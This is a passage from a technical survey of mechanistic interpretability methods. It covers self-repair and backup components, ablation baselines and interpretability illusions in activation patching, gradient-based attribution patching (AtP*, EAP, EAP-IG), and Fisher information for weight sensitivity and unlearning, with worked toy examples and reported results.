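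Layers also counteract each other without any patching. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). Interventions showed that the next layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output. Patching out one layer's contribution should therefore also remove some of the correction that follows. GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on patching, was one of the two families without this pattern, so that evidence may understate the problem in newer models.

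How much self-repair matters depends on how a researcher uses the scores. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit discovery only needs to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head whose effect falls from 3 to 0.9 after 70% compensation will still stand out. The ranking is less reliable among components with moderate effects. A head that contributes 1.0 with 70% compensation scores 0.3, below a head that contributes 0.5 with none.

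Comparing the direct effect with the total effect reveals this kind of self-repair, but only in what components contribute directly to the final answer. If a later head replaces an intermediate signal that other heads depend on, the direct effects may not show it. McGrath and colleagues say that detecting this would require ablating several components together. The comparison also doesn't determine which head to credit when one supplies the answer in the intact network and another supplies it after the ablation.

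### Redundant components drop out of circuits

Complete backup, an extreme form of self-repair, is the OR gate described earlier, whose inputs a researcher misses by noising them one at a time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) examine the effect on whole circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They also consider ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. Noising can miss inputs to OR gates and denoising can miss inputs to AND gates, but either method recovers every input to ADDER gates.

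Most methods for finding circuits use noising, and they also favour small circuits. Consider a network in which

B₁ = A₁ AND A₂

B₂ = A₃ OR A₄

output = B₁ + B₂

With every A switched on, the output is 2. A circuit that includes A₁, A₂ and A₃ but not A₄ also outputs 2, so it scores perfectly on faithfulness, and a search that rewards small circuits favours leaving A₄ out. But removing this supposedly complete circuit from the full network only halves the output to 1, because A₄ keeps B₂ on.

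This second test, removing the circuit and measuring what remains, measures completeness, and a faithfulness test can't replace it. Chen and colleagues run both a noising search and a denoising search to find the missing inputs directly. They assign connections that appear only under noising to AND gates, those that appear only under denoising to OR gates, and those that appear under both to ADDER gates. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

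In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary for the task. Real networks don't always fit these categories, however. For example, compensation that restores 70% of a lost effect fits neither an OR gate nor an ADDER gate exactly. Testing combinations of components would avoid the need for gates, but there are soon too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form a manageable 10,296 pairs, but 2¹⁴⁴ subsets.

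### The patched state may be one the network never reaches

Ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice strongly affects the result. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation uses the output's average over many prompts. Resample ablation copies the component's activation from a randomly chosen prompt. Counterfactual ablation copies it from a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, as in the patching experiments described earlier.

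Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which replacing a component's output can harm performance. In deletion, the network loses information that the component carried about the prompt. In spoofing, the replacement inserts false information. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributes. For example, if a researcher replaces the output of a head that has detected "Mary" with its output on a prompt about "Susan", the network loses "Mary" but also receives evidence for "Susan". Later components may then treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a contradictory mixture that never occurred in training.

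Li and Janson try to minimise spoofing by choosing the constant that does the least damage. For a component with output a, they look for

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss over the task's prompts

where the loss measures how far the ablated network's predictions depart from those of the intact network. They approximate a* by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage than the true a*. The average loss from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might pick, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

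"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compared six kinds of ablation on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, scoring each attention head and MLP block. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of these components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation. It also shows, for the median component, the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each method.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal loss as share of this loss |
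|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | Activation from a random prompt in the task | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over prompts with other names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Counterfactual | Activation from the same prompt with other names | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | 0.907 | 100% |

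For the median component, nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable without giving the network any more information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute all of this avoidable damage to spoofing. The high ratio for counterfactual ablation supports using matched prompts where they exist. But they take ingenuity to construct and may not exist for broad behaviours, while optimal ablation needs only a set of inputs.

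Optimal ablation also misses components that contribute the same amount on every prompt. In the toy network s = a·x + b, the component that outputs b always has the value 1. Mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace 1 with 1, so they give it a score of zero. Zero ablation lowers s by 1 on both prompts, which shows the component's constant contribution towards "Rome". The first three methods measure what a component conveys about the particular prompt, so a researcher who wants to measure constant contributions needs a different baseline.

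Rushing and Nanda point out that patching may produce a combination of activations that no input could produce, because it places a head's output from one prompt among activations from another. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that copying activations from another example avoids the unrealistic values that zero and mean ablation can produce, but this holds only for the patched component taken alone.

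Repeating an experiment with several replacement values shows which results depend on a particular value. Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation and holding the rescaling factor S fixed. In Pythia-160M, zero-ablating a head in the last layer could raise the right answer's score even when the head's direct effect was positive, and only rescaling could have caused this. Agreement between methods does not prove that the patched states are realistic, because nobody can list all the states that real inputs produce.

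### A patched direction may not be one the network uses

A whole activation often carries several kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within it, replacing the part of the activation that lies along that direction and leaving the rest alone. They often use optimisation to find the direction whose patch changes the output most. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch found this way can change the output by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use for the behaviour.

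A component with two outputs, d and c, is enough to show how. On the Colosseum prompt d is +1, and on the Louvre prompt it is −1, but no later component reads d. The value of c is 0 on both prompts, although later components would respond if it changed. Information about the landmark reaches the output by a separate route, which contributes x, so the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is

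s = x + 2c

The component's activation (d, c) is (1, 0) for the Colosseum and (−1, 0) for the Louvre. Suppose we patch the Louvre run along the diagonal direction, in which d and c increase equally. The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). Since c is now 1, s rises from −1 to −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, its value on the Colosseum prompt.

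Patching a component along the diagonal between two of its outputs can switch the network's answer completely, even when the component plays no part in the network's normal choice. This happens when one output differs between the prompts but has no effect, while the other could have an effect but never changes. Because the diagonal combines the two, the patch turns the difference in the first output into a change in the second. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples from the indirect-object task and factual recall.

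A simple check is to patch the whole component. In the example, copying the full Colosseum activation into the Louvre run leaves c at 0 and s at −1. It is a warning sign if patching one direction has an effect but patching the whole component does not. A second check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later components and patch only what is left. In the example, that leaves the c direction, and the patch does nothing because c is 0 in both runs.

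Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. They argued it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so the test can reject directions researchers would want to keep. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions.

The two groups agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how to interpret such cases. The whole-component check can raise false alarms. Suppose a component outputs the same landmark signal twice, and later components add one copy and subtract the other. Patching the whole component changes nothing, even though later components use both copies. The second check would still find an effect for either copy alone, so the two checks are more informative together. Neither check shows that a direction represents the concept it is named after, because another property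 that differs between the same prompts could produce the same effect.

### Scores depend on how researchers test a circuit

Even when a circuit passes these checks, its score may depend partly on the details of the test. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders (2024) studied how researchers measure faithfulness, usually by ablating everything outside a circuit and comparing the circuit's performance with the full network's. They found that scores were highly sensitive to apparently minor choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or individual connections, and which replacement values to use.

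The type of ablation also partly determines the task that a circuit has to perform. Mean activations over indirect-object prompts still encode that the prompt has two names and a gift, so a circuit may have to detect this pattern under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

Averages over prompts can hide failures too. If the full network has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, while a circuit has 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest, their averages are equal even though the circuit fails to favour the right answer on half the prompts. Scoring each prompt separately would reveal this without extra computation.

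### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested what happens when the task stays the same but the tokens change. The network sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and has to predict D. The researchers used five conditions: tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data, and a mixed control. They found circuits with ACDC, an automated search that removes a connection when patching it changes the output by less than a set threshold. Running it on five Pythia models, with three samples of tokens per condition, produced 75 circuits.

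The circuits varied considerably. In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column measures how much the connections specific to one condition help on the others. The researchers added these connections to the ones found in all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. The percentage is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the condition the added connections came from.

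| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Improvement that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Changing the word-frequency band altered the circuit only slightly more than drawing a new sample from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared fewer than 40% of their connections. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones, and circuits reached 99% to 102% of their original accuracy on new samples from their own band. In the four larger models, keeping only the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the smaller shared core had lost.

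Most of this variation therefore seems to come from the measurement. When several connections can each be removed without much harm, small differences between samples can determine which ones the search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this interpretation without relying on the discovered circuits. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

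A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules: copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can evidently detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but naturally trained networks may separate them less cleanly.

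The band on which the search had found a circuit kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation. That evidence is weak, since zero ablation reduced the three largest models' accuracy almost to chance, leaving little to compare. Under mean ablation the advantage was not statistically significant, but the estimates for those three models were larger, at about 5 to 7 points. Modest specialisation is still possible.

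Whether researchers evaluate a circuit by whole components or by individual connections had a much bigger effect. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Scored this way, the core shared by all five conditions looked 22 percentage points more accurate in the smallest model and 85 points more accurate in Pythia-1.4B than with only the selected connections. A nearly useless set of connections could therefore pass as an almost complete circuit.

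The reverse problem, in which low overlap hides similar function, also appears across tasks. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten language tasks in five models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and five tested its use, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. Circuits for the formal tasks overlapped little, but they performed one another's tasks better than they performed the functional ones, which suggests that they share some mechanism that the overlap did not reveal.

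Testing each circuit on the other conditions exposes misleading differences in structure. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend repeating the search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select. Neither step shows whether the search has found several descriptions of one mechanism or several independent pathways that do the same job. Distinguishing between these would require ablating several of the circuits together. Their search also kept or removed each connection at all token positions at once, so it could not detect two bands using the same connection at different places in the prompt.

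## Gradient estimates of patching effects

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component at each token position, so the number of runs grows with the size of the network and the length of the prompt. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 runs for a single pair of prompts, and patching its 307,200 MLP neurons would take about 31 million more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla 70B and a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them all would take about a month at a thousand runs a second.

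Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient of the metric. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents it as a way to choose which components to test exactly.

### The straight-line estimate

Treat the metric M as a function of one activation a, and hold the prompt and the weights fixed. Noising changes a from its clean value to its corrupted value. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

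M(a corrupted) ≈ M(a clean) + (a corrupted − a clean) · ∂M/∂a

so the estimated effect of the patch is

(a corrupted − a clean) · ∂M/∂a

with the gradient taken in the clean run. For a vector, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Suppose a head's output is (2, 1) in the clean run and (1, 3) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The estimate is (−1 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.2) = −0.9, so patching this head should lower the metric by about 0.9. To estimate denoising effects instead, as Nanda originally did, one takes the gradient in the corrupted run and reverses the subtraction.

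The method is fast because a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivative for every activation in the network. Two forward passes supply the activations for the two prompts. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, this replaces 120,000 forward passes, a speed-up that Nanda estimates at 30,000-fold.

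Nanda found the linear approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. One reason is the rescaling step, which divides the stream by its length. If two streams have length 1 and are at right angles, replacing the first with the second should give the second alone, but the approximation gives the sum of the two. Treating the divisor as a constant fixes this case. Kramár and colleagues calculate that this generally improves the estimate when the angle between the streams is above 60 degrees and often worsens it when the angle is smaller, though they did not test this in a real network.

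### Saturation and cancellation

A gradient describes the metric only near the point where it is computed. Suppose the metric is sigmoid(10a) for an activation a, so it is close to 0 when a is −1 and close to 1 when a is 1. Patching a from 1 to −1 changes the metric by almost exactly −1. But the slope at a = 1 is only about 0.00045, and multiplying it by the change in a, −2, gives an estimate of −0.0009. This is too small by a factor of about 1,100, and a researcher relying on it would discard a component that completely controls the output.

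Attention heads are prone to saturation. A head that gives 99.9% of its attention to one position barely responds to a slight change in its query or key vectors, although replacing them with vectors from another prompt may redirect its attention entirely.

Estimates can also fail when a component affects the output through two paths that nearly cancel, as happens in self-repair. If patching a head directly lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and the response of a later MLP block raises it by 1.8, the true effect is −0.2. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct path but 10% too high for the MLP block's response (1.98 instead of 1.8), the estimated total is −0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

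Both failures produce false negatives, which are components that matter but receive low scores. False negatives are more serious than false positives because researchers can catch false positives by running an exact patch on each high-scoring component, but they don't check the low-scoring ones.

### AtP* and its two repairs

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP*, a version of attribution patching with one repair for each failure.

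One way to handle saturation is to recompute the attention weights exactly. To estimate the effect of patching a query, the method computes new attention weights from the corrupted query and the clean keys, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. The linear approximation then applies only to the computation after the attention weights. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

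To deal with cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's output. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. In the example above, zeroing the gradient through the MLP's layer leaves only the direct effect of 2.0. If the network has 12 layers, zeroing it through the head's own layer gives 0 and zeroing it through any of the other ten gives 0.02, so the score is (2.0 + 10 × 0.02) / 11 = 0.2. The score matches the size of the true effect only by coincidence, but it is ten times the head's previous score, so the head is much less likely to be overlooked.

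The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues ranked components by their estimates, confirmed them by exact patching from the top down, and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. They compared attribution patching with three ways of patching many components together:

- patching random subsets and comparing the average effect with and without each component
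- patching fixed blocks, then searching the blocks with the largest effects
- dividing blocks into smaller blocks repeatedly.

Plain attribution patching clearly outperformed all three, as well as exact patching in random order, and AtP* improved on it. It lost only a little of its advantage on two unrelated passages of ordinary text, which suggests that it doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

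Of the two repairs, recomputing attention accounted for most of the improvement among attention components on a factual-recall prompt in Pythia-12B. Dropping gradients recovered a few neurons with large effects, but its extra backward passes sometimes used more compute than they saved. It also helps less when researchers average over many prompts, since paths that cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another. For that setting, Kramár and colleagues recommend recomputing attention for heads and using the plain estimate for neurons. AtP* did notably worse on the indirect-object task when they evaluated it against denoising instead of noising, and they could not explain why.

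The repairs do not guarantee that every important component scores highly, so AtP* includes a statistical check on lower-scoring components. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 highest-scoring components and patched random subsets of the others. For each remaining component, they compared the average effect of subsets that included it with that of subsets that did not. They then used a significance test to set an upper limit, at a confidence level such as 99%, on the effect of any of these components.

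The limit assumes that effects roughly add up when components are patched together. It also applies only to what exact patching would measure. A head with a complete backup has no effect when patched alone, so it can fall below the limit even though it is important in the intact network.

### From components to connections

A circuit includes connections as well as components, and there are far more of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks but 32,491 connections, because each block can read the output of every earlier one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

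1. Start at the output with every connection in place.
2. Replace the signal along one incoming connection with its value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how much further the predictions move from those of the full network, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
4. If the increase is below a threshold, leave that connection corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue through the remaining connections, working back towards the input.

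On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the network should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC can detect some backups that one-at-a-time patching misses, because it leaves rejected connections corrupted. If either of two connections can supply the answer, corrupting the first changes nothing, so ACDC rejects it. Corrupting the second then removes the answer, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested them in the reverse order, it would keep the first instead. Conmy and colleagues found that order affected their results in one case, and that the choice of metric and corrupted prompts often had a large effect.

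ACDC still needs a forward pass for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by scoring the connection from component u to component v as

(u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · gradient of the metric at v's input

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two methods on three tasks whose circuits were already known. EAP recovered the circuit better on two of them.

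EAP recovered circuits well despite its inaccurate estimates, because recovering a circuit mainly requires separating large effects from small ones. On the task of completing a Python function's documentation, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. The metric levelled off as the patch was applied more fully, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. The circuits found by hand are also an imperfect standard for judging EAP. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

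### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients reduce saturation by averaging the slope over several points between the two runs. For sigmoid(10a), take five points between −1 and 1:

| a | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.025 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |

The average slope is 0.43, and multiplying by −2 gives an estimate of −0.86. This is much closer to the true change of −1 than the single-point estimate of −0.0009.

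Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea to EAP and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, run the network on each blend, and average the gradients. Five blends were enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP.

Blending also allows researchers to use KL divergence as the metric, because the gradients on blended prompts are not zero. Plain EAP takes its gradients in the clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum, so every gradient is zero and every connection would get a score of zero.

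On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. The difference was largest on the tasks involving grammar and word categories. When the network had to match a verb to its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", EAP's circuit recovered none of the behaviour until it contained 1,000 connections. EAP had scored the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP block too low, while the other methods scored it highly. But on the indirect-object task, with the logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% faithfulness, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80%.

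Hanna and colleagues also examined why EAP-IG works better than EAP. EAP-IG agreed more closely with exact patching on roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most for a small circuit. Compared with EAP, its total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all connections was further from the exact ranking.

Adding scores across token positions can also hide important connections. If a connection scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, its total is 5. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured this cancellation on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Adding absolute scores, which cannot cancel, replaced 17% of the top 1% of connections, while drawing a new sample of prompts replaced only 4%. Their method, PEAP, scores each position separately and recomputes attention exactly, much as AtP* does. On the task with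 years, its circuits were as faithful as ordinary EAP circuits but had far fewer connections.

### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

EAP-IG has become the usual choice. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend it as the default in CircuitKIT, a software library they released in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The library's stable methods, tested on four families of models, also include EAP, ACDC and EAP-GP. EAP-GP replaces the straight path between prompts with one that follows the network's own gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG. PEAP and attribution patching with dropped gradients remain in the library's research tier, tested only on GPT-2 and the indirect-object task.

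*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses EAP-IG to study why language models express too much confidence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to choose where to edit knowledge. Both cite saturation as their reason for not using plain EAP. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, includes a variant that blends activations separately at each layer instead of blending the input once, which takes more computation in deep networks.

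Exact patching is still practical when researchers can narrow the search first. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) score attention heads with two pruning methods, a standard one and a version that gives higher scores to heads whose activations differ more between the clean and corrupted prompts. They discard only the heads that both methods reject, which shrinks the search by 56% on average. Exact path patching on the remaining heads then takes 60% to 93% less computation than on the full network.

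### Gradients in activations and curvature in weights

Attribution patching and Fisher information both use backward passes, but attribution patching takes first derivatives with respect to activations, while Fisher information describes a second derivative with respect to the weights.

In the toy network s = a·x + b, the derivative of s with respect to either component's output is 1. Attribution patching distinguishes the components only because it multiplies this derivative by the change in each component's output between the prompts. With a = 2, switching from the Colosseum prompt to the Louvre prompt changes the first component's output by −4 and leaves the second's unchanged, so the estimates are −4 and 0. Both are exact because s is linear in each output. Curvature is computed without a second prompt, so it includes no such change.

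When the metric is KL divergence, its first derivative with respect to activations or weights is zero at the unmodified network. EAP-IG gets a nonzero gradient by evaluating it away from the clean prompt, while Fisher information measures the curvature instead.

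## Fisher information as a measure of sensitivity to weights

Fisher information approximates the effect of every small weight change at once, so researchers can compare weights without perturbing them one by one.

### How far a weight change moves the output

Let p(y) be the probability that the network gives to output y on some prompt, and let g(y) be the gradient of log p(y), with one entry for each weight. The Fisher information matrix is

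F = average of g(y) g(y)ᵀ

The average is over the prompts in a dataset and, for each prompt, over outputs sampled from the network's own predictions. Each diagonal entry is the average squared derivative for one weight, and each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the derivatives for two different weights.

If d is a small change to the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

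KL ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

The KL divergence is the average of log p(y) − log p_new(y), with y drawn from the old predictions. The divergence and its slope are both zero at d = 0, so its Taylor expansion starts with the second-order term. The second derivative of the divergence at d = 0 is minus the average second derivative of log p(y). Because the probabilities always add up to 1, differentiating their sum twice shows that this equals the average of g(y) g(y)ᵀ, which is F.

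In the toy network s = a·x + b, suppose "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers and p is the probability of "Rome". When s rises, log p(Rome) changes at the rate 1 − p and log p(Paris) at the rate −p. The average squared rate is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). With a = 2 and b = 1, this is 0.045 on the Colosseum prompt and 0.197 on the Louvre prompt. Since x is +1 or −1, its square is always 1, so both weights have the same diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix, 0.121, which is the average over the two prompts. The off-diagonal entry is −0.076. Raising b by 0.1 should produce a KL divergence of about ½ × 0.121 × 0.1² = 0.00060, and the exact figure is 0.00061.

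### Four related matrices

Researchers measure curvature with several matrices whose names are easy to confuse. One is the Hessian, and *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) presents the other three below as approximations of it.

| Matrix | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss |
| Gauss–Newton | The Hessian without the part that comes from curvature in the logits themselves |
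| Fisher | Average products of gradients, with outputs drawn from the network |
| Empirical Fisher | Average products of gradients, with the labels in the data |

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain when the Fisher, Gauss–Newton and Hessian matrices are equal. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices are identical. Both equal the Hessian if the network fits its data perfectly, or if the logits are linear in the weights, as in the toy network. Otherwise the Hessian has an extra term that can make its curvature negative in some directions, while the Fisher matrix never has negative curvature.

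The empirical Fisher needs stronger conditions. It approaches the true Fisher only if the network's probabilities match the real label frequencies and there is enough data relative to the network's capacity. The table shows what a single prompt contributes to the diagonal entry of a weight when changing that weight changes s by the same amount.

| Probability of "Rome" | Fisher | Empirical Fisher, label "Rome" | Empirical Fisher, label "Paris" |
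|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

If the network gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "Rome" 90% of the time, the empirical Fisher is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which matches the true Fisher. If the label is always "Rome", the empirical Fisher is 0.01, which is nine times too small. This case is common in deep learning because large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. Kunstner and colleagues also constructed simple classification problems in which the empirical Fisher was badly wrong even at the minimum of the loss, although the models classified at least 85% of the examples correctly.

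For localisation, the choice between the empirical and true Fisher affects which inputs most influence the result. A few wrong predictions can dominate the empirical Fisher, so it gives higher scores to weights involved in the network's mistakes. The true Fisher depends on how uncertain the network is, regardless of the labels. Many researchers use the empirical version and call it the Fisher, sometimes for convenience. Saving computation is a poor reason to do this, because replacing the label with one output sampled from the network's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

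### From a matrix to a component score

Because the full Fisher matrix is so large, most component scores use only its diagonal, which requires squared gradients and stores one number per weight. K-FAC, a Kronecker-factored approximation, also keeps some of the interactions between weights in the same layer.

To score a whole component, researchers take either the sum or the mean of its diagonal entries. Suppose we add independent random noise to every weight in a component. The expected KL divergence is proportional to the sum if each weight gets noise of the same variance, and to the mean if each component gets the same total variance, split evenly over its weights.

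Ranking components by the sum of Fisher information over their weights can reverse the order given by the mean. In GPT-2 small, an attention head has about 197,000 weights in its four matrices, and an MLP block has about 4.7 million, or 24 times as many. If the average weight in the head has ten times the Fisher information of the average weight in the MLP block, the MLP block still has 2.4 times the head's sum. MLP blocks may therefore appear to dominate a behaviour only because they have more weights.

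A third score multiplies the Fisher information by the squared weight. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so the formula for KL divergence predicts a divergence of ½w²F. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced a score of this form in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), with the diagonal of the Hessian in place of the Fisher information, to choose which weights to remove from a trained network with the least harm.

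Accounting for the size of weights can reverse their ranking by Fisher information. For example, a weight of 0.01 with Fisher information of 1 is 100 times as important as a weight of 1 with Fisher information of 0.01 if importance is measured by Fisher information alone. If it is measured by squared weight times Fisher information, the larger weight is 100 times as important. The model's output is more sensitive to a small, fixed change in the smaller weight, but deleting that weight changes its value by only 0.01.

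Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses Fisher information to protect weights instead of removing them. When a network that has learned one task trains on another, the method adds a penalty proportional to

sum over weights of F × (new value − old value)²

with F computed on the old task. Weights that strongly affect the old task's predictions become expensive to move, while the rest stay free to learn. The penalty is the diagonal version of dᵀFd, so it approximates how far training has shifted the network's predictions on the old task.

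### Comparing two datasets

Some weights affect almost every prediction, so they have high Fisher information on any text. A weight that scores highly on prompts about landmarks may therefore not be specific to landmarks. To tie a score to one behaviour, researchers compute it on a dataset that shows the behaviour and on a reference dataset, then look for weights with a high ratio of the first score to the second.

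Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, built an unlearning method on this comparison. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) makes an image classifier forget part of its training data. For each weight w, let F_forget be its diagonal Fisher information on the images to forget, and F_all the same quantity on the whole training set. The rule is:

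- If F_forget > α · F_all, multiply w by β, where β is λ · F_all / F_forget or 1, whichever is smaller.
- Otherwise leave w alone.

The setting α determines how specialised a weight must be for the method to shrink it, and λ determines how much it shrinks. With α = 10 and λ = 1, which Foster and colleagues used for several tasks, a weight with a ratio of 50 shrinks to 2% of its value and a weight with a ratio of 5 does not change. Every weight selected at these settings loses at least 90% of its value, so the rule nearly deletes it.

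If the reference is the whole training set, the developer can compute F_all once and then discard the data. This choice also limits the ratio of F_forget to F_all. If the images to forget make up 1% of the training set, F_all is at least 1% of F_forget, even for a weight that no other image uses, so the ratio cannot exceed 100. If they make up 20%, the ratio cannot exceed 5, and a threshold of 10 would select no weights.

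Foster and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet18 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer. In one test, they tried to make the network forget the rocket class from a dataset with 100 classes of image. The last column below gives the success of a membership inference attack, in which a classifier predicts whether the network was trained on the rocket images.

| Network | Version | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets | Attack success |
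|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Original | 76.3% | 80.9% | 93.4% |
| ResNet18 | Retrained without rockets | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| ResNet18 | SSD | 74.5% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 88.9% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained without rockets | 90.1% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Vision transformer | SSD | 88.9% | 0% | 1.8% |

SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights to forget this class. An earlier method that used Fisher information to add noise to all the weights reduced the ResNet18's accuracy on the other classes to 1.2%, so it evidently matters to change only selected weights.

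The comparison works less well when the forgotten images resemble the rest. In another test, the network had to sort images into 20 broad categories and forget the pictures of the sea, which made up part of one category. A ResNet18 retrained without sea pictures still put 91% of them in the right category. The figure after SSD was 75%, so SSD had also damaged knowledge the network could have learned from other images. In the vision transformer, SSD removed too little. Accuracy on sea pictures stayed at 97%, compared with 95% after retraining, and the attack still succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 66%.

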